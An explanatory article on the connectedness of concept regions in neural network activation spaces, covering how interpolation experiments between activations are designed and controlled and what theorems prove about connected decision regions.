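# Connectedness of concept regions in neural networks and interpolation tests of whether a feature is continuous

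## What it means for a concept's region to be connected

A concept region is the set of inputs, or of internal states, that a neural network treats as having some property, such as all the pictures it labels "ship" or all the internal states that go with the word "Tuesday". The region is connected if any member can change gradually into any other without leaving the region. Otherwise, it consists of separate pieces. This matters to researchers studying what a network has learned because they usually give one name to everything in a region, and separate pieces may be a sign that the name covers more than one thing.

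### Activations and features

A neural network computes in layers. For a given input, each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list, called the layer's activation. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, an activation of d numbers specifies a point in a d-dimensional space. The space of all possible activations of a layer is called its activation space. Real inputs produce activations in only a small part of this space.

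Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running activation vector at each token position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer n is

hₙ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ),

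where h₀ is the vector for the token itself, Aₖ is what the attention part of layer k adds (mostly information from other positions) and Mₖ is what the rest of that layer adds. An experimenter can therefore add a vector of their own to the stream at one layer and watch what the later layers do with the result.

A feature is a property of the input that the network both represents and uses. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's strength predict the presence of a concept and that raising or lowering that strength change the network's behaviour accordingly. For example, if a quantity inside a model is high whenever the text contains the word "blue", and raising it makes the model write about blue things, that quantity is a fair candidate for a feature of blueness.

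Researchers disagree about what kind of object a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four usages: a single neuron (one number in the activation), a direction in activation space, a unit in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few recurring directions), and a component of a circuit. Many of these objects have a score, a single number that measures how strongly the feature is present. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), for example, defines such a score for every feature a layer encodes.

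### Regions and their shapes

There are two common ways to define a concept region. For a classifier, the region is the set of inputs for which a given label gets the highest output, called a decision region. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) asked in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* whether deep networks form one large region per label or many small ones. For a feature with score s, the region is the set of activations a for which s(a) > t, where t is a chosen threshold.

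Whether a concept's region is connected can depend on the threshold. Suppose a score reaches 0.9 in two places, and even on the path between them that keeps the score as high as possible, it drops to 0.4. The region then has two pieces at a threshold of 0.5 but only one at 0.3. A concept therefore has a nested family of regions, one for each threshold, and a claim that its region is disconnected should include the threshold at which it splits.

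The choice of score can also determine whether a region is connected. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes an older and still common method, the concept activation vector, which looks for a vector w and a constant b such that w·a + b is positive for activations a of examples that have the concept and negative for the others. The region where w·a + b exceeds zero is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it is connected whatever the network has learned, and there is no need to test this experimentally.

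A region is path-connected if, for any two points x and y in it, there is a continuous function γ from the interval [0, 1] into the region with γ(0) = x and γ(1) = y. It is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two such points, meaning every point (1 − α)x + αy for α from 0 to 1. In two dimensions, a disc is both connected and convex. A thin crescent is connected, because a path can follow the curve from one tip to the other, but it is not convex, because the straight line between the tips leaves the crescent. Two discs with a gap between them form a region that is not connected, even though each disc is convex.

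A star-shaped region is an intermediate case between the disc and the crescent. It has at least one central point that can be joined to every other point by a straight line that stays inside the region. In a five-pointed star, the centre is such a point, although the line between two neighbouring tips runs outside the star. Gärdenfors and Williams note in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* that every convex region is star-shaped and that, in most settings, every star-shaped region is connected. Neither holds in reverse. The five-pointed star is not convex, and a ring is connected but not star-shaped, because a straight line from any point on it to the opposite side crosses the hole.

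Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties, such as red or sweet, correspond to convex regions in a space of perceived qualities. In *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces*, Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017) object to this using a plot of age against height. Children grow as they age, so the region for "child" should be a slanted ellipse. But the theory measures distance across different qualities by adding up the differences along each axis, and under that measure a point lies between two others if it is anywhere in the box they span. A convex region must then be a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the box for "child" includes newborns as tall as twelve-year-olds. Star-shaped regions can leave out those corners and still have a centre that can serve as the prototype. Bechberger and Kühnberger grant that ordinary straight-line distance also avoids the problem, so whether a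 region is convex depends partly on the distance measure.

Connectedness, unlike convexity, does not depend on a notion of "between". Any continuous, reversible stretching or bending of the space preserves connectedness, but the same bending can turn a convex disc into a non-convex crescent. Connectedness is the weaker property but in one way the more robust, since networks bend their representations a good deal from one layer to the next.

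A flat drawing can mislead about whether a region is connected. A slice through a horseshoe can show two separate discs, although the horseshoe is one piece. In thousands of dimensions, a slice leaves out a great many paths that could connect the parts it shows. The three vision-language models (models that take both pictures and text) that Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* have residual streams with 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions. A projection can make the opposite error, because the shadows of two separate objects may overlap.

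### Three questions about the points in between

"Is the region connected?" can mean at least three things, and writers on the subject often slide from one to another.

Connectedness can be defined over the whole space of images or activations, including ones that would never come up in use. Two points are then connected if some path between them keeps the label, or keeps the score above the threshold. Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, ask whether such paths exist for both images and hidden layers. They stress that they are asking about the network's own classification, so a point on the path may be a "ship" to the classifier and noise to a person. They also cite the observation that most points in the space of possible images look like pure noise, so a path can run through a vast part of the space that contains no real pictures.

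Connectedness can also mean that a path exists through only the points that real inputs produce. Taken literally, this is never true, because text comes in separate tokens and any sample is finite, so the activations are scattered points with gaps between them. In practice, researchers ask whether the points lie close enough together, and they have to decide what counts as close. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) linked each of GPT2-small's activations for the years 1900 to 1999 to its ten nearest neighbours. They found that distance along the links followed the order of the years almost perfectly (a rank correlation above 0.99). This is good evidence about order but poor evidence about gaps, because they chose ten as the smallest number of neighbours that left no point cut off.

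*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) recorded activations in the image generator Stable Diffusion for ten concepts, such as horse, donkey and truck, using fifty prompts for each. Each concept's activations formed a separate cluster. Fairly tight clusters were to be expected, because the prompts for one concept differed from those for another only in the concept word. More varied prompts might well spread the clusters out or split them.

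The last question is whether the points along a path from one value of a concept to another represent the values in between. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that they do. They say that supporting it requires evidence both that the intermediate activations occur naturally and that they affect the model's later behaviour as an intermediate value should.

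Colour is a case where the last two answers may both be yes. Orange lies between red and yellow, has a name, and appears in many pictures. Savietto and colleagues showed vision-language models 100 hues spaced evenly around the colour wheel, one every 3.6 degrees, and averaged the activations for each. The averages formed a continuous ring, with orange between red and yellow. The greens were bunched tightly together, so a continuous concept need not be evenly spaced. Modell and colleagues found a similar pattern in language-model embeddings (vectors that summarise a piece of text), where colour names lie roughly in a loop, in colour-wheel order. They had first dropped pale colours, names that did not obviously refer to a colour, and some outliers, which will have made the loop look cleaner. Models that learn from text alone call for caution. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in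 Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared the distances between colours in six models, five of them text-only, with the distances that people perceive. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, most scores were between 0 and 0.2, and they were highest in the early-to-middle layers. A model may therefore put orange between red and yellow without matching the distances people perceive between the three.

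The choice of region also matters. A path from red to yellow leaves the region "red" quite early and passes through "orange", but it stays inside the larger region "colour" throughout. "Red" and "colour" can each be connected, but neither fact alone makes the change from red to yellow gradual.

The average activations for the seven weekdays lie around a circle in calendar order, and a smooth curve can be drawn through them. The network will compute an output for every point on that curve, and it may well behave as though some weekday were present all the way from Monday to Tuesday. In that case, the region "weekday" is connected in the whole space. But no day lies between Monday and Tuesday, so the gap might contain activations for late Monday night, activations for doubt about which day is meant, or nothing. Gupta and colleagues looked for both kinds of activation and found the gap largely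 empty. Even if activations halfway between the two days were common in real text, they could still mean only "Monday or Tuesday", in which case the gap would be occupied but would not contain an intermediate meaning.

### Connectedness and feature identity

Connectedness matters for feature identity, the question of whether two cases are the same feature, two features, or two values of one continuous feature. For example, if we collect activations for the word "bank", some will come from texts about money and others from texts about rivers. We would expect these to form two separate regions, and we would want to call them two features. Crimson and scarlet are also different, but they shade into each other, and most people would call them both red.

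This suggests the hypothesis that a name covers two features if its cases fall into two separate regions, and one feature if they form a single connected region. If the points in between also carry intermediate values, that one feature is continuous. The argument is that a connected region has no natural place to divide it, while a gap makes it easy for later layers to treat the two sides differently.

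The idea that a concept's region is connected is only a hypothesis, and there are cases against it. Crabbé and van der Schaar imagine a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Because the classifier has to separate tigers from zebras, the activations for "stripes" may well form two clusters, one for each striped animal. They count this as a single, well-encoded concept, and their method allows a concept's region to have several pieces. Whether they are right presumably depends on what the later layers do. If both clusters feed the same computation, they would make one feature. Modell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by defining a feature as a set of possible values with distances between them. The set may be discrete, in which case its representation consists of separate points. On that view, the days of the week could occupy seven separate regions and still be one feature.

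A single connected region may also hold several features. Under the definition, two otherwise separate regions count as one if a thin bridge joins them, even if no input ever produces the activations in the bridge. Single neurons also often respond strongly to seemingly unrelated concepts, which Barez and colleagues call polysemanticity. The activations in which such a neuron is above some threshold fill one side of a flat boundary. This region is connected, and even convex, but contains seemingly unrelated concepts.

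## How an interpolation experiment is run

An interpolation experiment moves from one member of a concept region towards another in small steps and records how the network responds at each step. The experimenter chooses two endpoints, the space in which they lie, a path between them, the number of steps and the quantity to record, called the readout. They then reduce the resulting curve to a score and compare it with the scores of controls. Each of these choices can change the result.

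In a typical experiment, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*) used two sentence fragments, "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The most likely next word is "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. They recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token of each fragment, giving activations A and B. Then they ran the model on the first fragment again, but used patching, which means replacing an activation during a run, to swap A for a point on the path from A to B. The remaining layers then ran as usual. They repeated the patched run for 50 evenly spaced values of α, the position along the path, from 0 at A to 1 at B.

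### Endpoints and layers

In these models, the activation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. Because the two fragments differ only in their last token, they share all their earlier activations, and at α = 1 the patched run is identical to an ordinary run on the second fragment. Janiak and colleagues also used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. With these pairs, the last position at α = 1 holds an activation from one passage while the later layers still use the activations from the other passage's first nine tokens, so the path ends at a combination that neither passage produces.

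An endpoint can also be an average of several activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, such as "What is two days after Monday?" and "What is three days after Sunday?". Averaging removes details specific to one question, but there may be no real input that produces the average. Gupta and colleagues keep these details by starting from the activation of a single prompt, subtracting the average for the day it names, and adding the point they want to test.

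In an image classifier, the experimenter can interpolate between the pixels of two images or between their activations at a hidden layer. The halfway point between the pixels of two photographs looks like a double exposure. Text has no halfway point between two words, so in a language model the experimenter interpolates between token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) or between activations at a later layer.

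The choice of layer affects the shape of the curve. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) interpolated at different layers of GPT-2 Large and always recorded the output of the last layer. Interpolating at earlier layers made the two ends of the curve flatter and its middle steeper. The number of layers between the interpolation and the recording mattered most. A step in the curve may therefore come from those layers, even if the concept varies smoothly at the layer where the interpolation is done.

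The result also depends on the token position. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and changed the activation at the weekday's token. Up to layer 14, this changed the answer to the intended day about 70 per cent of the time. By layer 22 it never did, presumably because the model had already copied the information to another position. Interpolating at that token in layer 22 would give a flat curve, which could be mistaken for evidence of one large connected region.

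### Paths

The simplest path is the straight line,

γ(α) = (1 − α)A + αB.

If every point on the straight line between the endpoints keeps the label, no other path needs to be tested. If some points lose it, a curved path that keeps the label throughout may still connect the endpoints.

A second option is an arc that keeps the length of the activation constant. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use the formula

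γ(θ) = cos θ · A + sin θ · |A| · u,

where |A| is the length of A and u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to A. To reach B, choose u in the plane of A and B, on B's side, and let θ run from 0 to the angle between them. The length stays constant because the two parts are at right angles and cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. If A and B have different lengths, the arc will end at a vector that points the same way as B but is too long or too short. Shinkle and Heimersheim deal with this by rescaling each point so that the length changes evenly from one endpoint to the other.

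When a concept has several values in a known order, the path can follow a fitted curve. Wurgaft and colleagues reduce the activations to 64 dimensions, average them for each value, and draw a cubic spline (a chain of cubic curves joined smoothly) through the averages. They then take even steps along the spline, so a path from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. The experimenter supplies the order of the values. Gupta and colleagues checked their order by confirming that the shortest round trip through the seven weekday averages visits them in calendar order. This check doesn't cover the path between the averages, which depends only on the spline formula.

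The result of an interpolation experiment can depend on the path taken between the endpoints. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frame of Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to climb out of a valley. They interpolated between the activations for two positions of the car, once along a straight line and once along a curve called a spline, and turned the points in between back into pictures. Along the straight line, the car became blurred or seemed to be in more than one place, then jumped to its final position. Along the spline, it drove smoothly up the hill. Someone who had tried only the straight line might have concluded that the network does not represent position continuously.

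The last kind of path starts as a straight line, and an optimisation algorithm bends it. Gu and Borovykh bend it to keep every point in the same class, while Wurgaft and colleagues bend it until the model's outputs follow the same route as its outputs on real questions. If the algorithm finds no path that stays in the same class, one might still exist, since no algorithm can try every path in a space of thousands of dimensions.

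### Readouts and scores

The label is the most direct readout for a decision region, because the path leaves the region exactly where the label changes. However, the label does not show how close the path came to leaving. The probability of the label does, as does its margin, the difference between the label's logit and the highest other logit. (A logit is the raw score that a network gives to each possible output before it converts the scores to probabilities.)

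Janiak and colleagues measured how far the output had moved from where it started:

d(α) = |F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))|,

where F stands for all the layers after the patch and the bars denote the length of the difference. They divided by d(1), so that each curve starts at 0 and ends at 1. This readout does not require a label or even a name for the concept, but it also gives no indication of what has changed. Nor does a value of 1 halfway along mean that the output already resembles B's, since it may have moved the same distance in another direction. Shinkle and Heimersheim use both ends, dividing the distance from A's output by the sum of the distances from A's and B's outputs. They point out that this has a blind spot of its own: two outputs can be far apart and still have the same ratio.

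Researchers can also compare outputs as probability distributions. Wurgaft and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, (1/√2)|√p − √q|, which is 0 when the distributions p and q are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Another common measure is the KL divergence, the average difference between the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, preferred distances between activations because plots of the KL divergence tended to hide the flat parts of the curve.

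All these readouts compare outputs at separate points, while sensitivity measures how much the output changes for a very small change in the activation at a single point. The Jacobian J is the matrix of these rates of change. Its entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which coordinate i of the output changes as coordinate j of the activation changes. A small change v in the activation changes the output by about Jv. The usual summary of J is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the activation space has d dimensions, dividing this norm by √d gives the typical change in the output per unit of movement in a random direction.

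The Frobenius norm may barely change even when sensitivity in one direction changes a lot. Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions and the output has a sensitivity of 1 to movement in every direction. The norm is then √4096 = 64. If the sensitivity in one direction rises tenfold, the norm rises only to about 64.8. Gupta and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity along their fitted curve and at right angles to it.

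Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the Jacobian norm rises sharply where the output changes fastest. Low sensitivity might also indicate that real inputs produce activations at that point. Gupta and colleagues use it this way, but say more work is needed to establish whether it is reliable.

To compare many pairs, the experimenter reduces each curve to a number. For d(α)/d(1), Janiak and colleagues used the maximum slope, which is 1 for a straight line. With 50 samples, a jump that falls entirely between two neighbouring samples has a slope of 49, so the number of samples limits how sharp a jump can appear. They computed the slope for each pair before taking the median. Averaging the curves first would turn jumps at different values of α into a smooth rise.

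Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim recorded the angle at which the output first changed by more than a set threshold. They first used one threshold for all directions but had to abandon it because some directions had up to 70 times as much effect as others. The strong directions crossed a threshold that suited the weak ones almost immediately.

### Three misleading results

Suppose a network chooses between two labels, and the difference between their logits, z, falls linearly from +8 to −8 along the path. The probability of the first label is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

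| α | Logit difference | Probability of the first label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8 | 0.9997 |
| 0.25 | +4 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | +1.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | −1.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −8 | 0.0003 |

The probability barely changes over the first quarter of the path and then drops sharply around the middle, so an even change in the representation looks like a step. If the logit difference had run from +1 to −1, the probability would have fallen from 0.73 to 0.27 in nearly a straight line. How abrupt the change looks therefore depends on the network's confidence at the endpoints. Plotting the logit difference avoids this problem. Janiak and colleagues plotted it for three pairs of dissimilar prompts and still found a jump, so the conversion to probabilities cannot have caused it.

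The straight line can also create a step by shortening the activation. If A and B have the same length and are at right angles, their midpoint is only 1/√2, or about 0.71, times as long. Many transformer layers rescale an activation to a standard length before using it, so their output depends mostly on its direction. In this example, as the activation moves along the line at a constant rate, its direction changes twice as fast at the midpoint as at either end. A readout that depended evenly on direction would therefore change fastest in the middle, even with no boundary there.

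Linear interpolation shortens the vector less when the endpoints point in similar directions. If the endpoints have equal length, the midpoint is √((1 + c)/2) times as long as either one, where c is the cosine of the angle between them. At c = 0.9, this ratio is 0.97. Janiak and colleagues expected length to stay roughly constant along most straight lines between activations, but this depends on c, so c is worth reporting.

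An arc removes the shortening at the layer where the experimenter interpolates. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that activations still became shorter near the jump, which by itself makes the rescaling step more sensitive there. They repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-2 Large from which other researchers had removed the rescaling, and the curves were almost the same, so a jump does not require rescaling. However, that version started as an ordinary GPT-2 and may have kept behavior it learned with the rescaling in place.

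The third problem is that the midpoint mixes the features of both endpoints. Suppose A and B each combine 100 features, with none in common. Their midpoint has all 200 features at half strength, and real text may never produce anything like it. An arc does not help much, since its midpoint has all 200 features at 71 per cent strength. If the endpoints share 60 of their features, the straight line's midpoint has those 60 at full strength and another 80 at half strength. This is closer to a normal activation, but it still has 140 features, compared with 100 at each endpoint.

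Heimersheim argues that this is normal because activation space is "spiky". The argument starts from the superposition hypothesis that a network can represent many more features than it has dimensions because only a few are active at once. In a toy version with three dimensions and eight features, two of which are active at a time, all permitted activations lie on planes through the origin, with empty space between them. In a language model, the planes would be flat pieces of perhaps 80 to 120 dimensions in a space of thousands. A line from one piece to another leaves the permitted activations almost immediately, unless its direction corresponds to a feature.

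If this is right, most interpolation experiments test how a model responds to activations that never occur in normal use. Heimersheim accepts that his own experiments on stable regions (parts of activation space where small changes hardly affect the output) are among these, and says this makes their results more confusing. He also mentions some evidence against the picture. Most features should be inactive most of the time, so a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, trained to detect one feature) should usually return little more than noise. But probes return substantial scores for most tokens. This could be because a probe picks up several features at once, and if so, the picture might still be right.

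### Between the samples

An experiment with 50 steps tests only 50 points, so it can miss a place where the path leaves the region and returns between two of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found this in a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. They varied the distance to an approaching aircraft along a straight line. Sampling suggested that the network advised "weak left" throughout one stretch, but an exact calculation showed a short section of "strong left" inside it.

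Their exact method works for networks made of piecewise-linear operations, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Along a line, such a network is a series of linear functions, and the algorithm finds every point where one ends and the next begins. Within each linear piece, every logit changes at a constant rate, so a label with the highest logit at both ends has the highest logit throughout. The calculation often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. The method does not carry over directly to standard transformers because attention is not piecewise linear.

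A less demanding approach bounds how fast the margin can change. Let L be the most the margin can change per unit of distance, and suppose two neighbouring samples have positive margins m₀ and m₁. The label cannot change within a distance m₀/L of the first sample or m₁/L of the second. These two stretches cover the whole gap if the samples are less than (m₀ + m₁)/L apart. If this holds for every pair of neighbours, it proves that the label is constant along the entire segment.

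For example, if the margins are 3 and 5 and L is 40, a spacing below 0.2 is enough. Gokcesu and Gokcesu (2021), in *Regret Analysis of Global Optimization in Univariate Functions with Lipschitz Derivatives*, give the lowest value that a function with this bound can take between two samples. For samples a distance h apart, it is

½(m₀ + m₁ − Lh).

At a spacing of 0.3, the lowest possible margin is −2, so the path might leave the region. This minimum would occur 0.125 from the sample with margin 3, which is the best place for the next sample. Choosing samples this way requires fewer than making the whole grid finer.

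L is hard to find. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the simplest upper bound on L is the product of the most that each layer can stretch a difference between its inputs, and that this product is usually far too high. If each of 20 layers could double a difference, the product would be about a million, and the samples in the example would have to be less than 0.000008 apart. Self-attention has no finite bound over all of activation space, but *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that it does have one when the inputs stay within a fixed distance of the origin. The points on a segment meet this condition, so a certificate for a language model is possible in principle, though the required spacing may be impractically small.

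The certificate needs only a bound that holds on the segment. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states that the smallest valid L for a differentiable function on a convex set is the length of its largest gradient there. On a segment, this is the steepest slope of the margin. Estimating that slope from the samples gives no guarantee, because the samples could miss a short exit that is also the steepest part of the path.

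### Controls

A jump between A and B may have nothing to do with the concepts at the two ends. To test this, Giglemiani and colleagues replaced B with random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations (the same average, and the same pattern of variation among the numbers). They moved from A in 100 equal steps. The output of GPT2-small changed fastest at step 41 on average when they moved towards a real activation, and at step 52 when they moved towards a random point.

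Giglemiani and colleagues' comparison may be flawed because they moved from A towards B. This adds some of B but also subtracts some of A, and the subtraction has a large effect of its own. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found this flaw in a similar comparison from Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024). When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two activations unrelated to A, real and random activations had almost the same effect. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report to say that he was less confident in the result.

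To test whether a direction is special, an experiment should compare it with a random direction, using pushes of the same length because a longer push usually has more effect. A completely random direction is still too weak a control, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others and a random direction doesn't reflect this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore added a stricter control by averaging the differences between 30 randomly chosen pairs of activations. The resulting direction has the usual pattern of variation but no particular meaning.

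Running the same interpolation on a network with random weights tests whether the architecture alone can produce jumps. Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves in untrained OLMo models and increasingly sharp ones as training progressed, so the jumps in those models came from training.

Synthetic activations test whether a model responds to artificial points as it does to real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues built them from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, replacing each unit active in a real activation with another that was active about equally often. In a second version, they also preserved the angles between the strongest unit and the others. In both versions, the model's output began to change sooner when they moved away from a synthetic activation than when they moved away from a real one. Matching the number and strength of active features was therefore not enough to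 make an artificial point behave like a real one, and the midpoint of a straight-line interpolation usually does not match even those.

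## What can be proved about connected regions

Sometimes a network's architecture determines the result of an interpolation test, so the test gives no evidence about what the network has learned. This is always true of a linear last layer, where every region is convex. For earlier layers, the main theorem that regions must be connected applies only to networks whose layers never widen, and few current networks are built this way.

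### The last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a logit for each label from the activation a of the layer before it:

zⱼ(a) = wⱼ·a + bⱼ.

The network chooses label j wherever zⱼ is the highest logit, which means that

gₖ(a) = (wⱼ − wₖ)·a + (bⱼ − bₖ) > 0

for every other label k. Each of these inequalities holds on one side of a flat boundary, and the set of points on that side is called a half-space. The region for label j is the part that all the half-spaces have in common. For any two points x and y in the region,

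gₖ((1 − α)x + αy) = (1 − α)gₖ(x) + αgₖ(y).

Since gₖ is positive at both x and y, it is positive at every point between them. This holds for every k, so the whole segment lies in the region. The region is therefore convex, and so connected.

Most classifiers then apply the softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities. As Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, explain, the largest output of softmax corresponds to its largest input, so the regions stay the same. The probabilities can't dip along a segment either. The probability of label j satisfies

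1/pⱼ = 1 + Σ exp(−gₖ),

where the sum runs over the other labels. Each term is a convex function, meaning that its value between two points is never above the straight line joining its values at those points. So 1/pⱼ never exceeds the larger of its two endpoint values. If two activations get the label "ship" with probabilities 0.90 and 0.95, every activation between them gets it with a probability of at least 0.90.

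In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens. Many models rescale the final activation before computing the logits. If the logits have no added constants bⱼ, rescaling doesn't change which logit is highest, so the regions are also convex before rescaling.

As with concept activation vectors, any feature read off by comparing w·a with a threshold passes the interpolation test by construction, even if w is a random direction, so passing is not evidence that the direction corresponds to one feature. The proof also covers the layer's full space, including activations that no input produces. To learn something about the network, the experimenter has to interpolate at a layer before the readout or check whether real inputs produce the intermediate activations.

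### From a later layer back to the input

A convex region in a later layer can correspond to several separate regions of inputs. The smallest example has one input, x, and two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x).

At least one of the units is always zero, and their sum is |x|. Suppose the network assigns a label wherever h₁ + h₂ > 1. This region is a half-space in the plane of h₁ and h₂, but the inputs that receive the label form two disconnected regions, one below −1 and one above 1.

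Interpolating from x = −2 to x = 2 gives opposite results at the two layers. At the hidden layer, the path runs from (0, 2) to (2, 0), and the sum is 2 at every step, so the label never changes. At the input, the path passes through x = 0, where the sum is 0 and the label is lost. The results differ because the network bends the line of inputs into an L, and the hidden-layer path cuts across the corner through its midpoint, (1, 1), which no input produces.

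A continuous function F maps connected sets to connected sets. If γ is a path from x to y inside a set, then F(γ(α)) is a path from F(x) to F(y) inside the set's image. So if all the inputs with a given label form one connected region, the activations they produce are connected at every later layer. If those activations are disconnected at some layer, the inputs must be disconnected too.

Separate pieces can merge, however. In the example, the inputs with the label produce two separate rays at the hidden layer, but their outputs form a single interval, because −2 and 2 both give an output of 2. This reasoning applies to all possible inputs, including noise, so a gap between the activations of a few thousand photographs does not show that the full region of inputs has a gap.

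### Layers that never widen

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that certain networks can have only connected decision regions. Their theorem is about feedforward networks, in which each layer takes its input only from the layer before. Hidden layer k has nₖ units and computes

fₖ = σₖ(Wₖᵀfₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

where Wₖ is a matrix of weights, bₖ is a vector of constants and σₖ is the activation function, which acts on each number separately. If the input has d dimensions and layer L is the output, the conditions are:

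- The layers never widen up to the last hidden layer: d = n₀ ≥ n₁ ≥ … ≥ nₗ₋₁, with l = L.
- Every activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, and its values cover all the real numbers.
- The matrices W₁ to Wₗ₋₁ have full rank, which here means that Wₖ has rank nₖ.

Every decision region is then an open, connected set, though it may be empty. The theorem holds for any output-layer weights and any number of labels, whether or not the network has been trained.

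The proof starts at the last hidden layer, where the region for a label is convex, and works backwards. The first step is to undo the activation function σ, which is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. Its inverse is therefore continuous and defined on all the real numbers, so it maps connected sets to connected sets.

The next step is to undo the multiplication by the weights. For a given y, the solutions u of Wᵀu + b = y are

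W(WᵀW)⁻¹(y − b) + ker Wᵀ,

where ker Wᵀ contains all the changes to u that have no effect on the layer. Since W has full rank and the layer doesn't widen, there is a solution for every y. As y moves through a connected set, the first term traces out a connected set too, and the second adds the same flat space to each of its points. The result is still connected. For example, if a layer turns three numbers into two, undoing it turns a disc into an infinitely long cylinder. Repeating both steps for each layer leads back to a connected region of inputs.

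The argument works because every point in each layer comes from some point in the layer before. In the |x| example, no point in the previous layer maps to (1, 1).

| Activation function | Strictly increasing | Values | Theorem that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU: t if t ≥ 0, otherwise ct with 0 < c < 1 | yes | all real numbers | any depth |
| ELU: t if t ≥ 0, otherwise eᵗ − 1 | yes | above −1 | one hidden layer |
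| Softplus: ln(1 + eᵗ) | yes | above 0 | one hidden layer |
| Sigmoid: 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | yes | between 0 and 1 | one hidden layer |
| ReLU: t if t ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | no | 0 and above | neither |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | no | above about −0.17 | neither |

The theorem for one hidden layer doesn't require the activation function to cover all the real numbers. It still requires a continuous, strictly increasing function, at most d hidden units and a weight matrix of full rank. The possible activations of the hidden layer then fill a box. The box and the label's region in that layer are both convex, so their overlap is convex, and the set of inputs that map into it is connected. In a deeper network, mapping back through the last hidden layer can give a set that is connected but not convex, and this set may overlap with the preceding layer's box in several separate pieces.

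Beise and Dias Da Cruz later showed in *Topological properties of basins of attraction and expressiveness* (2020) that the activation function may have flat stretches as long as its outputs cover all the real numbers. The obstacle for ReLU is therefore that its output is never negative.

### What goes wrong without the conditions

Nguyen and colleagues give a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and full-rank weights. One of its labels has a region made up of two pieces:

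ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) < 1, and x₂ > 4 + 2 ReLU(x₁).

The line x₂ = 3 runs between them. This requires the second hidden layer. With only one, any point u can move in a straight line to ReLU(u) without changing the layer's output, so the argument for one hidden layer still works.

Nguyen and colleagues left open whether their theorem for deep networks extends to ELU, softplus and sigmoid. Adapting their ReLU example shows that the theorem fails for softplus. The function softplus(βt)/β differs from ReLU(t) by at most 0.7/β, and the weights and constants can absorb the factors of β. A softplus network can therefore approximate the ReLU network as closely as one likes. Along the line x₂ = 3, the label's margin in the ReLU network is at most −1.4, so the line still separates the two pieces in a close enough approximation. The same argument works for ELU but not for sigmoid, which is bounded on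 both sides.

The theorem also requires that no layer be wider than the one before it, which is stricter than requiring that no layer be wider than the input. Nguyen and colleagues describe a leaky-ReLU network with two inputs, a hidden layer of one unit and then a hidden layer of two. No layer is wider than the input, but the second hidden layer is wider than the first. Working through its weights gives a disconnected region, where x₁ + x₂ is either above 2 or below −4. The last three layers contain a version of the |x| example. This network and the ReLU network above are both counterexamples to Huchette and colleagues' summary of the theorem, which is that a network needs a layer wider than its input to have disconnected regions.

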